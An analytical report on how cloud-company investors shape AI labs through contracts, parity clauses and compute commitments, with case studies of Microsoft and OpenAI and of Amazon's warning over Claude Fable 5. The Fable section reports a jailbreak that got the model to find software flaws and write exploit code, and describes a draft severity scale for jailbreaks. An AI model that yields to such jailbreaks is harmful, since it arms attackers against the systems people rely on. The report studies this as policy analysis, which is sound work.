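Amazon and Google can't vote for Anthropic's directors, but both have long commercial contracts with the company. A contract can oblige a lab to consult its investor, share its models or launch them on the investor's cloud, regardless of who sits on the lab's board. Labs and investors keep most of these contracts secret. The fullest public evidence comes from staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law and could demand to see them.

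### The FTC staff study

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to understand Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies had to hand over their agreements, including side letters, and describe how much influence they had over each other's launches, prices and hiring. The FTC can demand such information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

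The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on company documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. FTC staff state that it is not a formal legal or economic analysis, and they did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally. The views are theirs, not those of the commissioners who run the agency.

The staff had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out many passages and often wrote "at least one partnership" without naming it. Readers usually can't tell whether a term applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, and "at least one" might also mean all three partnerships.

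| Contract term | Partnerships in which staff found it |
|---|---|
| The investor can advise the lab's leaders | At least one |
| The investor gets advance notice of important decisions | At least one |
| Limits on the lab's dealings with other cloud companies | Multiple |
| Parity with the lab's own service | At least one |
| Access to the lab's models or research | Multiple |
| A contractual right to financial and performance data | At least one |
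| Exchange of engineers | At least one |
| A share of the lab's revenue | Multiple |
| Compute commitments | All three |

### Advice, information and engineers

A right to advise a lab or hear about its decisions early is weaker than a veto, but it still lets an investor object before the lab has announced anything, when changing course is easiest. The staff found that investors differed in how much they used such rights, and that the rights differed in how far they could affect a lab's daily work.

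Microsoft kept some access to OpenAI after giving up its observer seat on the board in 2024. A company spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would still receive information and that there would be regular meetings with stakeholders about progress, safety and security. The two companies had once shared a director, Reid Hoffman, who sat on both boards for more than three years.

An investor can learn from financial data how badly a lab needs its next payment. At least one cloud company received its partner's weekly revenue trends and could see how many customers used the partner's API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting AI's computing needs. Anthropic now publishes quarterly accounts, which makes some of this information less exclusive, but weekly figures and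 technical plans are still valuable to a company that sells a rival model.

Some investors could also use the lab's technology. In multiple partnerships, they had access to core assets such as models, training methods or source code, and sometimes they could test or sell them. One investor saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own model became competitive. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

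An investor's contractual right to use a lab's models matters for safety because a lab can only hold back a model if nobody else has the right to use it. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work alone. He was describing Microsoft's position, not a plan to overrule OpenAI, but a lab with such a partner has less control over what happens to its research.

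Engineers have knowledge that is hard to write down. Under at least one partnership, they could join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company told the FTC that these employees were "the primary vehicle" for sharing technology. These engineers might also help a cloud company understand a model's risks, although the FTC staff's examples were mostly about making models faster and better.

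### Exclusivity and the cost of leaving

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies confirmed the arrangement in 2023. Exclusivity gives a supplier influence because the lab can't switch to another provider if the two disagree about terms such as price or capacity. In return, Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's use alone.

A compute commitment can tie a lab to a supplier even if it isn't exclusive. In 2023 Anthropic promised to spend $4bn with Amazon over five years, the same amount Amazon had agreed to invest in it. Internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, though one cloud company said publicly that separate teams handled them. One investor put a large cloud commitment first on its list of reasons for the partnership. The staff suggested that a lab might accept a longer commitment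 than it wanted to get the investment and computing that came with it.

Changing supplier also takes technical work. Amazon's and Nvidia's chips use different software, so a lab that moves between them has to rewrite some of its code. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. A delay that long could put a frontier lab a generation of models behind.

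The cost of switching to another cloud supplier sets a rough limit on what a lab's current supplier can demand. Suppose switching would cost the lab $2bn, including lost sales. The lab would save money by agreeing to a change that cost it $500m, but it would do better to leave if the change would cost $3bn.

### A parity clause during a release

A parity clause requires a lab to offer its models through a partner as early and in as good a form as anywhere else. One cloud company internally described getting new models at the same time as its "core ask". It also sought equal features, prices and marketing, and equal pay for salespeople who sold the model through its cloud.

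At least one lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own API, so it could not release a new model on its API first or offer a substantially better one there to attract customers.

Suppose a lab wants to offer a new model only on its own API for the first month, so that its staff can watch for misuse and quickly block anyone who causes trouble. A clause in its contract with a corporate partner lets the partner insist on having the model from the first day. If the partner needs three weeks to prepare, the lab must either wait or hand over the model before launch, which gives more people access to an unreleased system. The lab could ask the partner to waive the clause, but the partner might want something in return.

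It is harder to tell whether the clause covers a limited release. Suppose the lab gives only 50 security teams access to a stronger model because it thinks the model could help hackers. If the clause applies only to models on general sale, the lab doesn't have to share the model with its partner yet. If it applies whenever any customer gets access, the partner can ask for the model too.

If a contract promises a cloud partner equal treatment in model releases and the lab releases a model to only 50 teams, the lab might satisfy the clause by letting the same 50 teams use the model through the partner's cloud. The partner could reply that equal treatment means choosing 50 customers of its own. Anthropic also limited the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, but it has not published the contract terms that would show whether any partner had a claim to the model.

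A parity clause lets a partner claim any better offer the lab makes to another customer, but the lab can still withhold a model from everyone. The clause mainly discourages cautious releases to a few users. A lab without that option might wait longer, but because waiting brings in no revenue, it might instead launch widely before the model is ready.

### Exceptions for safety

The FTC staff describe no safety exception to the parity clause, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because they summarised the contracts and redacted many details. Anthropic's October filing doesn't show whether there is an exception either. Rijo lists its 33 exhibits, which include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom but apparently no contract for selling Claude through a cloud company, where a parity clause would most likely appear.

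Under OpenAI's current agreement with Microsoft, new OpenAI products should launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't or chooses not to support them, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). This public exception lets Microsoft turn down a product, but it doesn't clearly let OpenAI withhold one from Microsoft because of a safety concern.

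A lab would have the most freedom if it alone decided when a safety exception applied, but its partner might fear that the lab would use the exception to get a month's head start on every model. As a compromise, the lab could delay a release immediately and an outside expert could check its reasons afterwards. Cloud companies may agree to a delay even if the contract has no safety exception, since they would share the blame if a model they sold helped someone commit a serious crime.

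### Microsoft's changing terms with OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the best public example of how such terms change, because the companies have announced each main revision. Microsoft began as OpenAI's only cloud provider, with an exclusive licence to its technology and a share of its revenue. These terms would apply only until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.

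| Term | Before 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Azure only | Other clouds allowed, but some API products only on Azure | Any cloud; new products normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, until AGI | Exclusive; models and products until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | 20%, until experts confirm AGI | 20% until 2030, up to a total cap |
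| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must confirm it | No longer affects the payments |

Microsoft's exclusivity weakened in steps. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. OpenAI agreed to use Google's cloud that summer. In October, when OpenAI restructured, Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of Azure services.

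In February 2026, Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, a role Microsoft might have expected to keep. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft signalled it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud.

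The original AGI clause gave OpenAI unusual power over Microsoft, its largest investor. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to that system. In principle, this let the non-profit's directors keep OpenAI's most powerful technology away from a company that wanted to sell it. The clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that OpenAI had built it.

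The October 2025 agreement gave an independent panel the final word on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. It also extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. Under the April terms, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* interprets this phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The change removes the incentive to argue over a vague milestone, but it also removes a way for OpenAI to cut off Microsoft.

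Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue Microsoft earns from OpenAI's technology. Particle News' *openaimicrosoft deal caps revenue share at 38 billion* puts the cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $38bn, a figure the companies have not announced. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190bn of sales. Until then, Microsoft earns 20 cents on each dollar OpenAI takes in, which gives it a reason to want quick releases. After that, Microsoft would gain from OpenAI's growth only through its shares in OpenAI and its own sales of products that use OpenAI's technology.

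Microsoft has lost much of its contractual influence over OpenAI, but it still has a licence until 2032, an early claim on new products, and OpenAI as a large customer. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI still planned to buy an extra $250bn of Azure services. It is unclear from the published terms whether Microsoft could still use a model if OpenAI's safety committee had halted its release.

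### Whether several suppliers protect a lab

A lab that can buy computing from several companies should be better able to refuse a demand from any one of them. OpenAI's history supports this, since it gained more freedom from Microsoft as it added Google and Amazon as suppliers. But Microsoft may have had its own reasons to loosen the deal. It was short of computing capacity and had begun using Anthropic's models in its Copilot products, so exclusivity had become less useful to it.

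Anthropic is a harder test because its suppliers have longer and firmer contracts. Sean gives these minimums and yearly averages from its November filing.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn |

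Google's share is the largest, at about 48% of the yearly total, and it may grow. Anthropic expects to buy another $125bn to $150bn of computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, which is not included in the minimum. Amazon's contract has grown from an average of $0.8bn a year in 2023 to $11bn. Microsoft's contract started at $30bn in November 2025, according to AllMind.

Amazon is unlikely to get Anthropic to release a model sooner by openly threatening to cut off its computing. Cutting it off would probably be a serious breach of contract, which could free Anthropic from its minimum commitment. Amazon would be risking $110bn of orders, about 19% of its cloud business's total backlog. Anthropic could also keep running on Google's and Microsoft's computers.

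Amazon could apply quieter pressure that would be harder to resist. Without necessarily breaking a contract, it could be slow to offer extra capacity, charge more for it or promote its own Nova models to customers who might have bought Claude. While computing is scarce, a supplier can replace a lab more easily than the lab can find another supplier. One cloud company wrote in an internal document obtained by the FTC that it could resell or use any equipment it built for its partner, so it had little to lose if the lab failed to pay.

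Anthropic's own threat to leave is also weak, because it can freely shift only the spending above its contractual minimums. If it moved $3bn of work from Amazon to Google and fell $3bn short of its Amazon minimum as a result, it would pay Google $3bn and still owe Amazon $3bn. AIStockWire classes $441.7bn of Anthropic's $671.5bn in signed computing contracts as non-cancellable. It found no other buyer with non-cancellable contracts, though OpenAI's terms are mostly unknown.

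Anthropic has somewhat more freedom because it has the right to cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

SpaceX offers Anthropic looser terms. In SpaceX's prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors found a contract between the two companies worth $1.25bn a month, or $15bn a year, until May 2029. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's average annual minimum with Google. The contract gives Anthropic an alternative, but not a secure one, because SpaceX can also cancel.

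Anthropic depends much less on its suppliers for money than it used to. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that cloud companies were by far the largest source of both funding and computing for the labs they studied. By the end of September 2026, before its listing, Anthropic had cash, short-term investments and unused credit worth about 2.1 times what it owed under its computing contracts over the next year. A supplier's threat to withhold its next investment would therefore have little effect.

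The contracts can still push Anthropic towards faster releases even if no one makes a threat. The three minimums average about $34bn a year, and delaying a model doesn't reduce them. Zinner notes that Anthropic's finances improved in early 2026 because revenue grew faster than the cost of computing it had already ordered. A long delay could reverse this. Anthropic has enough money to afford one, but its leaders would know how much each month of delay cost.

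The cloud companies also help sell Claude through their marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The share for the first nine months was about 44%, which implies that it fell to roughly 40% in the third quarter. In a post about the study, the FTC asked how cloud companies might steer customers towards their own models. If Amazon did this, some customers would probably buy Claude elsewhere, but others might stay because they already buy most of their software through Amazon.

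Having several suppliers helps Anthropic most when their interests differ. If Amazon wanted a model offered only on its own cloud, Google and Microsoft would have good reason to object. But all three earn more when Anthropic's customers use more computing, so they may all prefer an early release. If each also had a parity clause, entitling it to offer new models as soon as Anthropic does, Anthropic would need to satisfy all three before it could try a new model on its own service first.

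## Recorded cases of investor influence on safety and release

Share classes and contracts give investors ways to influence a lab, but they don't show how often investors use them. Most of the recorded cases come from OpenAI, because its co-founder Elon Musk sued it and Microsoft over its shift from non-profit research to business. The lawsuit made private messages and sworn testimony public. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents and cautions that Musk's side had picked the latest batch to support his claims. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the messages are still good evidence of what OpenAI and Microsoft said to each other.

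| Case | What the investor wanted | Its lever | What happened | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sales push, 2022–2023 | Revenue soon | Its next investment | OpenAI aimed for $100m of revenue | Good: testimony and messages |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | A trial with real users | Access to the model | Microsoft went ahead without the joint safety board's approval | Fair: testimony and press reports |
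| Sam Altman's dismissal, 2023 | To keep OpenAI's staff away from rivals | Job offers to all of them | Altman returned within five days | Strong on the offers, weaker on their effect |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Better terms for its stake and licence | A veto over changes of structure | Microsoft got 27% and a licence until 2032 | Good: testimony and contracts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Early access | Unclear | At least four investors got access, and so did many other organisations | Weak |
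| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Disputed | A warning to the US government | Anthropic withdrew the model for nearly three weeks | Strong on the events, weak on the motive |

### Microsoft's push for revenue

In 2022 the goal that people at OpenAI mentioned most was $100m of revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice-president. Murati testified that Altman said the target was important for getting more money from Microsoft, which was considering an investment of up to $10bn. OpenAI hired more salespeople in response.

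In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Sam Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman asked whether Nadella had a preference, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". OpenAI launched the paid version on 1 February, slightly later than Altman had hoped, because of legal problems.

These messages show pressure to sell, not pressure to skip safety tests. Altman had his own reason to hurry, since OpenAI was short of computing power and had turned away 50 million people. There is no sign that Microsoft asked OpenAI to launch ChatGPT. Two of OpenAI's directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the launch from screenshots on social media, so the board that was supposed to protect OpenAI's mission had less say over it than the company's managers did.

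### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to decide whether models were safe to release. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in another product. They had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

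The board gave Microsoft a part in OpenAI's release decisions, even though Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI. It also gave OpenAI a part in decisions about Microsoft's products, but OpenAI's role seems to have failed. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation.

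Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think this model was a large risk. The incident matters more as a precedent, because a review that one partner can skip offers little protection against a dangerous model.

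Microsoft first denied having used GPT-4 in the test and later confirmed that it had, according to Madhyamam. In February 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". That could be true of an earlier test, since GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, but the statement did not mention the later GPT-4 test.

Similarly, Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot in February 2023 even though OpenAI had reportedly urged caution. Jacob Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, thinks OpenAI's warnings proved right, because Microsoft soon had to limit how many replies a user could get in one session. In both cases Microsoft could make its own decisions without influencing OpenAI's, because it had the model and a search engine to put it in.

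OpenAI may have bypassed the review too. At the trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that the lawyer asked an expert witness to assume this, so it is an allegation rather than a finding. If it is true, the board was weak because neither company's leaders felt bound by it.

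### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The India test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's non-profit board to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023, according to TechCrunch. The board said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid". Its members had also read a report by Ilya Sutskever, a fellow board member and then OpenAI's chief scientist. In it, according to Piedmont Exedra, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe AI.

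Microsoft had put $13bn into OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It learned that the board was firing Altman only when Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them. Microsoft soon extended the offer to all of OpenAI's employees. It estimated that matching their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them would cost about $25bn.

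Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for these people to "go to our competition". Courthouse News adds that he wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and to stop Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. The board never gave him a specific explanation for the dismissal he was trying to reverse or contain.

Hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft, and on 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible, since they could leave without losing the value of their shares. But the offer may not have been decisive, since Brockman and several researchers resigned on the first evening, before any offer,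 and many others had already told Altman they would follow him.

Microsoft also had a say in who replaced OpenAI's old directors. Altman texted its executives about candidates, and Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board. Neither was appointed. GeekWire called this "a shadow veto". The names became public only when Nadella testified in May 2026, two and a half years later.

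The veto had limits, as the economist Larry Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought him "too risky". None of the people Microsoft proposed in the messages was among the first three directors, although one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board later. According to GeekWire, Nadella told the court that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the conversation.

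GeekWire reports that when Nadella was asked why none of his candidates for OpenAI's board had a background in safety, he said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". This is probably the best available evidence of how an investor's priorities can affect safety even when the investor is not hostile to it. Microsoft chose people for stability and for their distance from its rivals, and it helped reverse a decision that directors had made partly over safety.

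Nadella also told reporters that "surprises are bad" and that OpenAI's governance would have to change (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Microsoft then had an observer on the new board until 2024.

Microsoft's strongest formal power dated from 2019. Major changes to OpenAI's structure needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so OpenAI needed its consent to become a public benefit corporation in 2025. SoftBank added pressure to complete the change, because a funding round it led depended on OpenAI finishing by the end of the year. Together, the two investors influenced when and on what terms OpenAI dropped its limits on investors' profits, though neither was deciding on a model's release.

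### Who got access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws, to members of Project Glasswing. The release is a useful test of whether ownership brings privileges. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners. At least four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, directly or through a parent company: Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations got access.

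Anthropic said it chose these organisations because they build or maintain software on which much of the world depends. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest cloud services, so they would have been on almost any such list. Their inclusion is therefore very little evidence that owning shares in Anthropic helped them. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had admitted an investor with a weak claim and turned away a similar company that owned no shares, but it has not published a list of the organisations it refused.

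SK Telecom's short time in the programme suggests that a small stake gave an investor little influence. The company was not in the first group. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US government approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then added about 50 others, apparently including SK Telecom.

SK Telecom may have made it harder for Anthropic to release its next frontier model, though unintentionally and for reasons unrelated to its shareholding. Herrera and Nolan report that the growing list, and SK Telecom's place on it, damaged trust between Anthropic and US security officials. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* treats the episode as a possible trigger for the restrictions that followed in June.

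There is no public evidence that SK Telecom, NTT, LG or Samsung has ever asked Anthropic to change a safety policy or a release date. They would have little bargaining power, because the $204m that SK Telecom has invested since 2023 is about what Anthropic earned in revenue every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A telecom could still influence a lab by sharing its knowledge of its own networks, for instance by reporting how criminals use a model for phone fraud, but it could do that as a customer without investing.

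### Amazon's warning about Fable

Amazon is the clearest case of an investor that pressed, or appeared to press, for more caution. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards) and reported it to Anthropic.

On 11 June Andy Jassy mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

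The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the model down. It then required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether this was avoidable. An official told Axios the government had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei refused to fix or withdraw it, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's side says the first warning included no details of the threat, and that the jailbreak was simple and worked on other models.

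The technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's method got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their systems. Anthropic was judging its own product, but government testers also rated the safeguards as very strong.

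Amazon's motive is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) suggests that Amazon's researchers may have been alarmed by what they saw, or that Amazon may have been glad to hinder a company whose models compete with others Amazon sells. The second reading leaves open why Amazon would put its own investment at risk. Its shares and notes in Anthropic were worth about $200bn at the price of the May funding round, so even a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost it about $2bn. Amazon was also losing sales of Fable through its own cloud.

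Jassy may not have expected so severe a response. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, so officials may have been looking for a reason to act. Whatever Jassy intended, Amazon had influence because officials trust a large cloud company on security. It did not use its shares or a contract, and a company with no stake in Anthropic could have made the same call.

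Anthropic brought Fable back on 1 July with a new filter, added in response to Amazon's warning. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it may not make the model much safer, and it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic's July draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If a jailbreak adds nothing to what other tools can do, scoring stops at the lowest level. Based on Anthropic's account of the tests, Amazon's discovery would probably have been placed at that level.

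This work may give the three investors more lasting influence over safety than the June dispute did, because labs and governments could use the scale to decide when a model must come off the market. All three also sell their own AI models, so they share an interest in a scale that doesn't force withdrawals over minor flaws. They are taking part as technology companies, alongside partners that own no shares in Anthropic.

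### Costs that Anthropic accepted

Anthropic has made several safety decisions that cost its investors money. For two months after announcing Mythos Preview, it withheld its most capable model from ordinary customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. None of the three companies objected publicly. They had access for their own security work, and they would also have been harmed if hackers had used the model against their systems.

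In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the staff working on its safeguards against hacking. It also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, knowing that this would annoy users. A cloud company that earns a fee on each sale of Claude loses a little revenue whenever a customer gives up on a blocked request.

When Fable returned in July, Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". If any of these partners had a parity clause, either it didn't cover such a case or the partner accepted the delay. This is a weak test of partner influence, because the delay lasted only a few days, followed a government ban and may have been purely technical.

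Fable's rules on keeping customers' data may have cost Anthropic more. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the rules in its October prospectus, and he lists them among the likely reasons for its slower growth in the third quarter. He also mentions unpopular new versions of Claude, a strong rival model from OpenAI and a seasonal dip, so nobody can say how much revenue the data rules cost. Earlier in the year, Anthropic lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms for using Claude.

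Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's prospectus timid, although the company reminds investors of its public purpose on the cover. He thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal company. He also reads the prospectus as largely ruling out a slowdown in AI development unless the whole industry joins in, and as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

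A prospectus is a sales document that lawyers vet for legal risk, so it may be a poor guide to how Anthropic will behave. But if Mowshowitz is right about the tone, Anthropic was already adjusting what it said about safety to suit future shareholders. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advises investors to consider whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

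### Why a quiet record proves little

Nobody has published evidence of Google or Nvidia pressing Anthropic to change a release. Such pressure probably doesn't usually become public, so the lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an investor has privately pressed a lab, and that one such case in ten comes to light. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50), or about 47%.

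The OpenAI messages became public because a wealthy co-founder sued. Amazon's role in June became public because people talked to reporters, while the company said of its conversations with governments that "we don't share the details of these discussions". The contracts that might show an investor's rights have many redacted passages. Public cases also tend to involve disputes, so the record will miss cases where an investor and a lab quietly agree to launch early.

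Much investor influence may leave no written record. Microsoft had the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and Nadella testified about a later right to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. Partner employees who work with a lab's staff every day can make the partner's wishes clear without a formal request.

A lab may also act on what it thinks its investors want before they ask. In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted to "make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". An investor seldom needs to threaten a partner this eager to please. If OpenAI had then released a product sooner to please Microsoft, Microsoft might never have sent a message asking for it.

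Anthropic's most cautious releases came in 2026, for which there are two possible explanations. Its customers' payments easily covered its computing bills that year and it depended less on investors than before, which may have made it more willing to hold back a model. Its models also became good enough at hacking that year to need holding back. One lab's history isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

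## When a minority stake counts as a merger in Britain and Europe

Merger control is the law under which competition authorities review acquisitions, including some minority stakes, for harm to competition. In these reviews, authorities can order companies to hand over contracts and internal messages, so they sometimes see influence that investors and labs keep private. Merger control doesn't cover safety, but officials often have to work out whether an investor can affect a lab's strategy, which includes what the lab releases and when.

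Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published five decisions on deals between large technology companies and AI labs. It blocked none of the deals, and in four cases it concluded that it had no power to review them.

### How the British test works

The CMA first asks whether two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", meaning they have come under common ownership or control. British law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of votes. De facto control is the power to determine a company's policy without such a majority. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect that policy without determining it. An investor that moves up a level creates a new merger in law, even if it buys no more shares.

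A stake of 25% or more generally gives its holder material influence, and a smaller one can if it comes with something like a board seat, according to Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026). The 25% figure comes from British company law, which lets a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes block the most important shareholder resolutions. Under its long-standing guidance, the CMA may examine any stake of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones.

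A deal that gives the investor at least material influence counts as a merger only if it also meets one of three size thresholds. The rules changed in January 2025, after most of the AI decisions.

| Threshold | In 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The target's UK turnover exceeds £70m | It exceeds £100m |
| Share of supply | The two businesses overlap and together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK | The same, but at least one must have UK turnover above £10m |
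| Hybrid | Did not exist | One business has at least a 33% share of some product or service and UK turnover above £350m |

The hybrid threshold does not require any overlap between the two businesses, as Bird & Bird's *UK competition law powers* explains, so it can cover deals between a supplier and its customer. The target must still have some connection with the UK.

The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from when the deal closed or when the important facts about it became public, whichever is later.

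The CMA assesses harm only if a deal meets all these conditions, so a finding that it has no power over a partnership doesn't mean the partnership is harmless. The Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* describes two stages of assessment. In Phase 1, officials consider whether there is a realistic prospect that the merger will substantially lessen competition. In Phase 2, a separate group decides whether that is more likely than not.

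### The Google and Anthropic decision

The CMA invited comments on Google's partnership with Anthropic in July 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 24 October and closed it on 19 November, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). By then Google held non-voting shares and convertible notes, supplied computing and sold Claude through its cloud. It also had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

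That right came from a private side letter, first signed in October 2022. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that officials learned of the letter's terms in April 2024, while they were investigating Amazon's partnership with the same lab. Without that investigation, they might have learned of them much later.

Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and its notes would convert into more non-voting shares. The CMA therefore considered whether Google might still influence Anthropic through its advice. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when deciding its commercial policy. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and they would not always want what Google wanted. Amazon and several other shareholders also had industry expertise.

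The point about other investors is good evidence that Google could not steer Anthropic towards Google's cloud or away from competing with Gemini. It is less convincing on matters where the investors agree. If Google and Amazon both wanted Anthropic to grow faster, similar advice from both could be more persuasive than advice from one.

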